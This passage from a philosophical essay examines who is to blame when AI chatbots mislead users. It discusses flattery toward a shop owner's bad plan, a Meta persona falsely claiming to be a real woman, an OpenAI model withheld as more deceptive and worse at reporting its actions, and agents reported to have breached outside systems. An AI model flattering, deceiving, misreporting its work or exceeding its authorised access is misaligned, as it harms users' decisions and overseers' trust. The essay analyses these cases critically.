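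The defence works for the general rule but less well for the cancer example. Whoever wrote the example had imagined a person asking about a deadly disease, knew that the answer was false, and classed it as acceptable. That is hard to describe as caring whether the person gets good reasons. The people who approved the document may not have read every example in its 200 pages, in which case their fault is more likely negligence. The rule alone doesn't show that any Meta chatbot gave this advice, so it is much better evidence about foresight and care than about outcome.

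Horwitz reports one bad outcome, the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had suffered a stroke and become easily confused. He exchanged messages on Facebook with "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta. It told him repeatedly that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. One evening in March 2025, he fell on his way to catch a train there and was fatally injured. Meta declined to comment on his death.

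The deployer chooses a chatbot's persona and decides whether it may claim to be human. Horwitz found nothing in Meta's standards to stop a chatbot from telling users that it was real or from proposing to meet them. The rules he describes show that Meta expected false statements and romantic talk, but not that anyone there had thought about chatbots inviting users to meet. Livia Garofalo, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, therefore went too far when she argued in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* that, given the document, one could say Meta had essentially predicted the outcome.

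But Meta could have foreseen them. A company that lets a flirtatious persona claim to be a real woman should expect some users to try to meet her, and the obvious precaution is to forbid the claim. A fall in the dark is also closer to that risk than the balcony was to the risk the drunk driver created, because a confused man who sets out at night to meet her is in danger on the way. Four months after his death, when Meta had less excuse for not having thought of the risk, the persona was still claiming to be real and suggesting dates in chats with a Reuters reporter.

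The company's motives are less certain. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected an emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on the remark. If the report is accurate, it suggests that he weighed safety against appeal and found the restrictions excessive, but it doesn't show that he had thought about chatbots falsely claiming to be human.

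### A model that OpenAI held back

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users liked the model in A/B tests. In late September 2026, it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks with less human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, which reported her remarks, also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive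 Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

In both cases, OpenAI had a model that was better in some ways and a warning from its own staff or tests. It released the model in 2025 but not in 2026, which is some evidence that it had learned to give such warnings more weight. Part of the fault in 2026 concerned users' reasons, since someone who reads a false report of what a model has done can't judge whether to accept the work.

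The comparison has limits. In 2026 the warning came from recorded evaluation results, which are harder to overrule than a feeling that something is wrong. OpenAI was also under far more pressure after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July and one of its models had accessed an Australian health database. A company that cared only about its reputation might have withheld the same model. Withholding a model that flattered users and that they loved would be better evidence that OpenAI cared about more than its reputation.

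OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*), about seven weeks after it cancelled the release of another version. If delays are typically this short, a developer that ships a model over its testers' objections can't easily claim that waiting would have cost too much.

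## Many contributors, and the company as the careless party

Hundreds of people may work on a chatbot before its release, and each can truthfully say that they did only a small part of the work. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson thought the usual responses, which blame either the people at the top or the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted voluntarily.

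Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes her observation that the most obvious causes of a mishap often lie far from the decisions behind it. The obvious cause of the shop owner's trouble is the chatbot's reply, but people decided what to reward long before he typed anything. Nissenbaum also noted that in many companies, nobody is responsible for all the decisions about a piece of software. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that when users help build a system, others can shift the blame onto them. A company might say, for example, that by pressing the thumbs-up button, people like the shop owner taught its chatbot to flatter.

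### Three teams and a limit of five

Suppose a company scores its chatbot for flattery and has a rule against releasing any version that scores above 5. The current version scores 0. One team gives the chatbot a better memory, another makes its tone warmer, and a third gives more weight to users' ratings. Each team tests its change on the current version, gets a score of 2, and passes. The company then combines the three changes and, without testing the result, releases a version that would score 6.

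Each change made a difference here, because the score would have been 4 without it. With four such changes, the score would have been 8, and removing any one would still have left it at 6. Each team could then say that the model would have broken the limit even without its change. So asking whose change made the difference doesn't always show who was at fault.

A team that didn't know about the other changes was not careless, because it checked its own work, which was well within the limit. But a team that knew the other two scores could have added them up and should have told somebody. If it knew only that other teams were working on the same release, it should at least have asked whether anyone would test the result.

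The person who designed the procedure is easier to blame. If she knew that the company combined changes, she could have foreseen that small increases would add up, and one more test would have caught the problem. Dividing the limit among the teams would have been a worse precaution. An allowance of about 1.7 points each would have stopped these three changes, but it assumes that the effects simply add. Three changes that score 1 each might score 7 together if the warmer chatbot used its memories to please people. (OpenAI did test the combined GPT-4o update, but not for flattery.)

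But perhaps when she wrote the rule, the company released changes one at a time, and she left years ago. Managers gradually began to combine changes, and each assumed that the old test was still good enough. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, says that organisations often acquire defects through many decisions and omissions over a long time. The people who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it, and those who could fix it may not know about it. In this version of the example, it may seem that only the company was careless.

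### Three firms instead of three teams

Finding who was at fault is harder still when the contributors work for different firms. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that software now often depends on a group of organisations, each controlling its own part. Even a home thermostat may use data from a weather service, which relies on other people's thermometers. The firms may not know of one another or understand much about a firm one or two steps away. Cobbe and her co-authors call this limit the accountability horizon.

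Chatbots have similar supply chains. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, distinguishes the providers who train a model, the integrators who build software around it, the deployers who put it to use, and the overseers. It finds that applications routinely have no one named as accountable for them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that firms may take responsibility only for the component they control and ignore harm elsewhere.

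Imagine that the shop owner used a business-advice website. The model behind it scores 2 for flattery, a software firm adds 2 by instructing it to be encouraging, and the website adds 2 by instructing it to keep customers happy. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation can see only the prompts it wrote, so the website's owner might not have been able to find out where the flattery came from. But she could have typed in a few hopeless plans and read the replies. The accountability horizon may excuse her for not knowing the cause, but not for failing to test what she offered to the public.

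*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This seems right, and it gives the website a large share because only the website had the finished product. The supplier's share grows if it knew its model flattered people and kept this secret, or if it changed the model without telling anyone, since the website's tests would be out of date.

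### A judgement that nobody in the company holds

To say that a company was careless when none of its employees was, we have to treat the company as more than a collection of people. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view of well-organised groups. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without attributing goals and beliefs to them. He takes this as a provisional reason to think the goals and beliefs are real. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians on a street, or even workers who go on strike together. It presumably doesn't cover three firms that barely know of one another either, so in the website example we have to judge each firm separately.

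A group can even hold a judgement that all its members reject. Suppose three managers at a company have to decide whether a chatbot is ready for release. By company rule, it is ready if it corrects users' mistakes, admits when it is unsure, and praises only good plans. The managers decide by majority vote whether it meets each requirement.

| | Corrects mistakes | Admits when unsure | Praises only good plans | Ready for release |
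|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three managers think the chatbot isn't ready, because each thinks it fails a different one of the three requirements. But each requirement has two managers out of three who think the chatbot meets it, so the company judges that it is ready. The company's judgement depends entirely on what its managers think about the requirements, not on what they think about readiness. List and Pettit's work shows that this kind of mismatch is hard for groups to avoid if they want consistent judgements. The managers may still be at fault if they see the result and keep quiet.

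A company has no feelings apart from those of its members, so we have to judge whether it cares about giving users good reasons by what its decisions depend on. Suppose a tester discovers that the chatbot praises every business plan. If no meeting, rule or manager could change the release because of this discovery, the company's procedures are indifferent to whether users get good reasons. This would be disregard on the company's part, even if every employee would be sorry to hear about the shop owner.

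The company with the three teams is different because it had a limit on flattery and would have held the model back if it had known the score, so negligence is the better charge. Disregard would be the better charge if employees had repeatedly pointed out the missing test and the company had no way to act on what they said.

### Does blaming the company hide the people in it?

Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible. He argues that all its members are then equally to blame or all of them are excused, whatever each of them did. The members also suffer many of the consequences when the organisation is punished. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals and blaming such things as a "failure of imagination". Readers of its report could not tell who had failed to do what, so they could not tell which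 jobs needed to change.

Thompson suggests describing the failure more precisely. We may find nobody who caused a chatbot to flatter millions of people, but we may find a particular manager who began combining changes without checking that the old test still worked. The manager could be at fault without having foreseen these three changes. Thompson thinks competent officials should expect common kinds of failure, and small changes that add up are surely one of them. So even when whoever wrote the rule left long ago, someone besides the company may well be at fault.

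In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) are also suspicious of the idea that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. They think philosophers have reached such conclusions too quickly, mainly because of a faulty method.

List can reply that a company's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility rather than replacing it. He uses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have made up the shortfall.

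The shortfall is weak evidence on its own. A driver who glances at his phone for a second may kill someone, and the harm seems out of proportion to the fault even though only one person was involved. A better reason to blame a company is that it has duties that no employee has alone. The company with the three teams offered its chatbot to the public, so it owed users a reasonable test of the whole product, which no single team owed them. The company still has that duty after the responsible manager resigns.

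Thompson himself accepts that organisations can be responsible in some way, so long as investigators also look for responsible individuals. He recommends appointing particular people to watch for defects in an organisation's structure. If the company put someone in charge of testing combined changes, that person would be to blame the next time the changes went untested.

### If the company is careless, why not the model?

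If a company can be careless because its procedures are indifferent to users' reasons, it seems that a model can be careless for the same reason. A model can't care about users, but neither can a company, except through its members. List argues that companies and sophisticated AI systems can both represent how things are, have goals and act on them. He suggests that we could think of a company as an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

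One difference is that people make up a company, while they usually only build and deploy an AI system. If the shop owner complains to the company, his complaint can reach someone who understands what it is like to lose one's savings. But a critic will say that if the understanding belongs to the staff, so does the blame. One possible answer is that the three managers all understood the chatbot's faults well enough, and the company got the wrong result because of how it combined their votes.

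A more important difference is that only the company can act on criticism. If the shop owner tells the chatbot that its advice ruined him, it will probably apologise, and it may explain exactly what was wrong with his plan. But the next person with a hopeless plan will get the same praise, because the apology doesn't change the model. The company can explain why it rewarded approval, admit that this was a mistake, compensate the shop owner and train the model differently. When we blame someone, we are partly asking for a response like this, so it makes more sense to blame the company.

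Some companies ignore every complaint, but that doesn't excuse them, because they could respond. Their directors could set up a complaints department next week, whereas an ordinary chatbot can't decide what its next round of training will reward.

These differences are matters of degree, and they might not last. A model might one day remember criticism, judge whether it was fair, and change how it treated all its users. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that organised groups can be responsible if they are moral agents, and in a later paper he tentatively says the same of AI systems, though he adds that moral agency requires more than pursuing goals. Others, including Hakli and Mäkelä, deny that either groups or robots can be morally responsible. If a company can be at fault, it seems hard to rule out fault in every possible machine. But one can still consistently say that the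 company was careless and the shop owner's chatbot was not.

Even if a model could be at fault, its developer would not necessarily escape blame. List points out that parents play a large part in making their children who they are, but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He thinks people are responsible for what an AI system does only if they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. A company that trains and runs its own chatbot does all three. Unlike the parents of an adult, it can also retrain or withdraw the chatbot.

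List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that demanding moral machines is too much, and that agreements about liability work only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. The company with the three teams gave such grounds by failing to test what it released.

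### Competition as an excuse

A company might admit that its chatbot flatters people but say that competition left it no choice, because users would leave a candid chatbot for a rival that flattered them. This argument combines two excuses, that the company was forced to do it and that holding back would have made no difference.

The second excuse, that candour would make no difference, works only if nearly all the company's users would leave for a rival. Suppose the company has a million users and would lose 100,000 of them by making its chatbot candid. Those people would get flattery from the rival, but the other 900,000 would get better advice.

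The first excuse appeals to compulsion, which Thompson counts as a genuine excuse, but the prospect of losing a tenth of its users does not compel a company to act. A threat of bankruptcy is more serious, though a company that can survive only by misleading its customers has a reason to change its business.

Competition can still affect how much precaution a company owes. It may be unreasonable to expect a small firm to delay a release for a year while it looks for subtle forms of flattery that nobody knows how to measure. But competition doesn't excuse the company with the three teams, because testing the combined model would have cost very little. The company also can't excuse itself by pointing out that its rivals skip the same test, since they may all be negligent.

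The excuse can also be insincere. A company that regretted flattering people would still be candid wherever it could do so without losing users, and it would welcome a rule requiring its rivals to be candid too. A company that does neither probably doesn't mind the flattery.

### Whom do users blame?

Users disagree about who is at fault. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people about 11 "dark patterns", or kinds of manipulative or deceptive chatbot behaviour. For each pattern, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one and discussed who was responsible.

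When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model, two blamed the user and two blamed no one. When a chatbot made up academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 blamed the company and two blamed the user. Shi and colleagues found that people often blamed companies when they thought a behaviour was deliberate. This may explain the difference, since a false licence number looks more like something a person planned than invented references do, which look like a malfunction.

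The participants were all between 18 and 29, and they judged short examples rather than advice they had relied on. We therefore can't infer from the results how the general public would divide the blame, and no survey could settle who deserves it. But the results are some evidence that a company may escape criticism when its chatbot's behaviour looks like an accident, even if the company could have prevented it. Shi and colleagues conclude that human organisations should be accountable, whatever users think.

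In another scenario, a chatbot guessed a user's IQ and praised them extravagantly, and six participants blamed the user. One said that users trust chatbots blindly. This seems harsh, because only 17 of the 34 participants recognised the flattering reply as manipulative, even with a neutral reply beside it. The shop owner had nothing to compare the reply he got with. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not have helped him much either, unless it also said that they tend to favour the user's own ideas.

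## The responsibility-gap argument and its critics

A developer accused of carelessness could reply that nobody is to blame for what the chatbot told the shop owner, because nobody can foresee what a system that learns will do. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the subject, uses a phrase from Philip Pettit to describe this as a deficit in the moral "accounting books".

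### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts with ordinary machines. He argues that a user who knows how a machine will behave takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault because nobody expects a candle to do that.

Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The lift has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the wait.

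1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could predict it and had enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither predict nor control the behaviour it learns.
3. The machine itself is not something we can blame.
4. So nobody is to blame for that behaviour.

Matthias says little in defence of the third premise, but *Instrumental Robots* gives the usual reason, that only moral agents can be responsible and current systems aren't moral agents. Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap.

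The lift goes on learning after installation, so factory tests soon go out of date, whereas the model behind a chatbot usually stays the same between updates. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) point out in *Irresponsible Counselors* that each reply depends on fixed weights, the prompt, a random draw and any memory the deployer has added. Matthias accepts that one can learn about a trained network by testing it, and a chatbot's developer can test the same model that users will get.

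### Sparrow's weapons

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about war. Sparrow imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners or avenging other robots, and there is no error in its targeting or its orders.

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. They may not have been, because they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The machine can't be responsible because we couldn't punish it, since punishment has to make someone suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are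 independent enough that their commanders don't control them but not mature enough to answer for what they do.

He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because we owe it to the people we kill in war to make sure someone can answer for their deaths. This argument does not support such a strong conclusion about business advice.

Sparrow also concedes that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that people can't always predict what it will do, it would be much like long-range artillery. Gunners know that some shells will land in the wrong place, and whoever orders them to fire is responsible for those shells too. The responsibility gap arises only if the weapon really chooses its targets. On Sparrow's reasoning, the shop owner's chatbot is closer to artillery, because its training is enough to explain the praise and we don't have to suppose that it had any purposes of its own.

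Some people will say newer models choose, since they write out intermediate steps and compare several possible answers. Keshet replies that these models still select an answer by its likelihood, its consistency with other answers or an outside score, and don't weigh reasons as reasons. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes the premise that we can't blame the systems themselves, but blaming a system would not clear its developer of blame.

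### Predicting an answer and predicting a tendency

Although nobody could have predicted the exact words that the chatbot would send the shop owner, its developer might still have predicted that it would tend to praise bad plans. Whether Matthias's argument succeeds depends on whether blame requires predicting the exact words or only the tendency.

Matthias dismisses statistical prediction in a footnote, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. This is true, but blame doesn't usually depend on a guarantee. We blame a drunk driver for hitting a cyclist even though he couldn't predict which cyclist he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone.

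In another of Matthias's own examples, a program looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which leads to more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm, because he favoured the less harmful kind of error and people know the program's limits. That defence works only because the programmer could predict how often the program would make each kind of error. By the same reasoning, a bad choice between predictable tendencies can count against a developer.

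Tendencies matter even more when the fault is indifference to reasons. Even if the developer had foreseen the exact sentence telling the shop owner to trust his instincts, which Matthias says is impossible, this would not have shown that the model was indifferent, because indifference depends on how its praise varies from plan to plan. Predicting the model's tendencies, which Matthias dismisses, would have revealed the fault.

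The lift's mistake also differs from flattery because it was a failure to meet the objective. Matthias says that machines that learn by trial and error must make mistakes on the way to doing well. The executive's wait was such a mistake, since the lift was supposed to keep waits short. But when training rewards approval, a model that praises a hopeless plan scores well. A developer can often anticipate this fault by asking which bad answers would earn a high reward. Matthias also insists that we need learning machines, but it doesn't follow that we need one that learns to flatter.

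Matthias could answer that this shows only that the developer was wrong to release the chatbot, not that the developer is to blame for this particular reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he calls that "a different point". The two are hard to separate, because tracing lets us blame a drunk driver for the collision as well as for the drinking. In the same way, it lets us blame the developer for a reply that shows the tendency the developer should have found.

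His argument succeeds for some traits. If a fault appears in a proportion p of conversations, a developer who runs n independent tests has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing it at least once.

| How often the fault appears | Chance that 300 tests show it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 83% of conversations | Almost 100% | 2 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

A small firm that runs 300 tests has a fair excuse for missing a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations. A company with hundreds of millions of users has a weaker one, because it can automate 30,000 tests and because even a fault that rare would affect many people.

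Relying on the figures also assumes that the tests resemble real conversations. A developer could not have predicted flattery that appears only with types of users or writing styles it had no reason to test. Nor could it have predicted a trait that surprised specialists when training first produced it, at least until they published the result. Matthias is right that the developer is not to blame in such cases, but he is wrong to extend this to learning machines in general.

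Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, object to the emphasis on knowledge and control. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people understand their own minds poorly and have imperfect control over their actions, yet we hold one another responsible. This is a good reason not to set the standard too high, since we could hardly blame anyone if blame required a full understanding of what produced an action. But some knowledge must matter, or we couldn't distinguish a developer that ignored a known tendency from one that had no way of finding it.

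### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps, and that systems which don't learn can create them too.

The gap he described concerns culpability, or blame for a wrong, which depends on what someone intended, knew or controlled. An indifferent chatbot creates this gap only if its developer could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented the indifference. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly escape blame will take less care. The worry is less serious if companies are also to blame for skipping inquiries they had a duty to make.

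Moral accountability concerns people's ability to explain their actions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system and can't explain the diagnosis to her patient. An indifferent chatbot creates a gap in moral accountability even when someone is clearly to blame. The company may be able to explain why its model tends to flatter people, but probably not why the model gave this particular reply. If the shop owner asks the chatbot itself, its answer may depend more on what pleases people than on what happened.

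He also has trouble explaining his decision. If his wife asks why he put their savings into a shop, he can say only that the chatbot called the idea bold. If it had worked through his sales figures with him, he could have given her reasons, even if no one understood its inner workings. His trouble comes from the chatbot's indifference to reasons and would remain even if engineers could explain every step of the computation.

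Bertina and Shakeri apply the idea of a responsibility gap to people who use language models as counsellors. They describe "advisory intimacy without a subject", in which the user feels understood although nobody is there to understand him. They cite a study in which people rated ChatGPT's advice on 50 personal dilemmas as more balanced, empathetic and helpful than newspaper columnists' advice, but still said they would rather take their own problems to a human. This may be because a columnist can answer for her advice.

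Bertina and Shakeri also claim that no human agent is "straightforwardly responsible" for a chatbot's advice, partly because responsibility is spread among designers, providers, regulators and users. That may be true of a single reply, since nobody wrote it. But someone could still be responsible for the chatbot's tendency to give such replies, and there is no responsibility gap if several parties share the responsibility.

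Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their decisions to a public forum, such as a parliament or a court. The shop owner's private conversation doesn't raise the issue, but it would arise if a city council used the same chatbot to decide which new businesses should get grants. A rejected applicant could ask why the council had supported a shop with no customers, and the council might know only that the software had recommended the proposal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that public bodies often buy such software from private firms that can't or won't explain it. They cite Virginia Eubanks's reports of contractors who did not disclose why their systems had made mistakes about people's welfare benefits. The council could avoid much of this gap by refusing to buy software whose recommendations come without reasons its staff can check.

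Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. There is a gap in it when the people who make or use a system don't recognise that duty, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it. In one of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's examples, a manager at a technology company sincerely believes that she benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that any harm to people's well-being or privacy is not her concern. A manager who thinks this way about the reasons her chatbot gives people shows disregard. Another manager may know that flattery is bad for users but lack the training to address it, or the strength to resist pressure from above.

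This gap can exist long before a chatbot misleads anyone. The word "gap" is misleading, though, because it may suggest that nobody is at fault. A manager who thinks users' interests are none of her business is failing in a duty, and we can blame her for that unless something excuses her.

### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to human beings, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then it is a mistake to demand that someone be held responsible, and there is still no gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The risks of autonomous machines*. Either the harm is blameless, or the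 blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether a machine's risks are morally acceptable.

The dilemma fits chatbots well. If the chatbot's developer could have found the flattery with two tests, the developer is to blame. If nobody had reason to look for the fault, the shop owner was unlucky, as he would have been if a new road had unexpectedly taken his customers away. He may still feel that someone ought to answer for the advice, and Tigard has to call this feeling a mistake. But people feel this way after pure accidents too, so the feeling alone is weak evidence of a responsibility gap.

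*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in which people in the United States, Japan and Germany were willing to hold humans responsible for harm caused by AI systems under their supervision. Critics who deny that there is a responsibility gap can take this as a sign that the public agrees with them. Those who believe in the gap, like the philosopher John Danaher, fear that the wish to blame somebody will lead people to blame the wrong person.

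Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that there may be gaps in culpability but don't find them new or troubling. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and that society accepts this as long as the risk was as low as technology allowed and was fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care requires for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it requires for AI. This objection is now somewhat weaker for flattery, because developers know several of its causes and several ways to test for it, so we can say at least roughly what reasonable care requires.

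Peter Königs also thinks that gaps exist but need not be a problem. Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because a responsibility gap is by definition something that ought to bother us. This objection is mostly about words, since Königs could call the same cases "blameless harms" and ask what is so bad about them. The better reply to Königs is that, in practice, victims may go uncompensated and companies may grow careless. But a company that did nothing wrong can still compensate victims, and blaming companies for skipped tests can keep them careful, so neither problem shows that someone must be to blame for every harm.

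*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) lists Johannes Himmelreich among those who challenge the gap. He disputes the premise about control, arguing that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can control whether it does harm, even if she doesn't decide how it carries out her order. A manager who approves a chatbot's release is in a comparable position. She doesn't choose its words, but she decides whether people will receive advice from it, and she can withdraw it. This makes her a candidate for blame, but she may not be at fault, since she may have had good reason to trust the model.

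Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues add in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that credit is harder to deserve than blame. Negligence is enough for blame, but credit for a good result requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. The paper is mainly about people who use generated text, but the asymmetry applies to developers too. The growth company that trained its chatbot with a free scoring system deserves little credit for the resulting good advice. If the advice had been bad, the company's managers could not have escaped blame by saying they had put no thought into it.

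### Owing something without being to blame

The careful developer, which ran every reasonable test and still released a chatbot that flattered the shop owner, is not to blame. But it would be strange if its staff heard what happened to him and felt it had nothing to do with them. Trystan Goetze tries to explain why with his idea of moral entanglement, which Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf describe in *When AI Moves Downstream*. He compares developers to parents whose child has done harm and to citizens whose country has. People in these positions can properly feel ashamed and accountable without having done wrong, because of their connection to whoever did. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility.

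Grodzinsky and colleagues accept the idea but warn against using it as a general excuse. Developers must anticipate problems and reduce them before release, and those who don't are more directly responsible. They also think the connection is stronger for some kinds of software than for others. Someone who writes a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, has little responsibility for what other people build with it. Developers of language models have more, partly because they choose the training data.

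Developers can feel bad about a harm without accepting an obligation. In 2023, a bug in open-source software let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and Sam Altman wrote that "we feel awful about this". Grodzinsky and colleagues interpret this as expressing regret while placing responsibility on the people who wrote that software. Entanglement makes a difference to the shop owner only if it requires developers to do something, such as tell him what went wrong, correct the model and warn other users.

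Maximilian Kiener suggests that people can voluntarily take on answerability, which *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* describes as the obligation to explain and justify conduct. Before releasing a chatbot, a company could undertake to answer for the chatbot's advice. It would then owe the shop owner an explanation whether or not it had been careless. We already accept that people can create obligations this way by making promises.

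A person can't take on guilt in the same way. A manager who announces that she takes full responsibility for something her colleague did without her knowledge may have to answer questions about it, but she doesn't become the one who did wrong. A company that agrees to answer for a chatbot can promise to explain what it rewarded, what it tested and why it thought the model fit for release, but it can't promise to explain every sentence, because there may be nobody who can.

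Another difficulty is that a company that doesn't care about its users is unlikely to take responsibility voluntarily. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* avoids this by arguing that programmers, their companies, hospitals and doctors *ought* to take responsibility for opaque medical systems. It seems reasonable to say the same of a company that profits from advising millions of people. Even if its chatbot's flattery was not evidence that the company disregards its users, a refusal to answer for the chatbot's advice would be some evidence of it.

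## Meaningful human control: whose reasons the model follows

Responsibility gaps might never arise if somebody kept the right kind of control over a system from the start. In the debate about autonomous weapons, people call this meaningful human control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, credit the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. They find broad agreement on the ideal, but no universally accepted definition and much disagreement about how to put it into practice.

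Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why involving a human in every attack isn't enough. A soldier who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on takes part in every attack without knowing enough to control any of them. Similarly, the shop owner had the final say over his savings, since the chatbot only gave advice, but its reply left out the fact he most needed.

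### Guidance control and the two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on guidance control, a theory of responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is his own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside and know that he should help, but be unable to leave the house, so his reason for helping doesn't affect what he does. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. By contrast, someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen that method, so he is still responsible for the decision.

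When people act through a machine, the machine becomes part of this process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore turn the two requirements into conditions on the whole system, including the people who design and use it.

- Tracking. The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however much software or machinery separates people from the result.
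- Tracing. The system's behaviour must be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it. This person "understands or is in the position to understand the capabilities of the system" and its possible effects. The same person also understands, or could understand, "that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of those effects and their own role.

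The tracing condition extends the reasoning about the drunk driver to cases that involve several people and a machine. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, a person's belief tracks a fact if the person would hold the belief if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. The program tracked the background rather than the animal, since it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

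### What the chatbot's praise tracks

We can test the shop owner's chatbot the same way, by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the company rewards approval because people who like the answers come back. The earlier invented figures then show how the chance of praise would change if the owner's plan were sound, or if the company stopped caring about return visits and dropped the reward.

| Change | Chance of praise before | Chance of praise after |
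|---|---|---|
| The plan becomes sound | 83% | 99% |
| The company stops rewarding approval | 83% | 20% |

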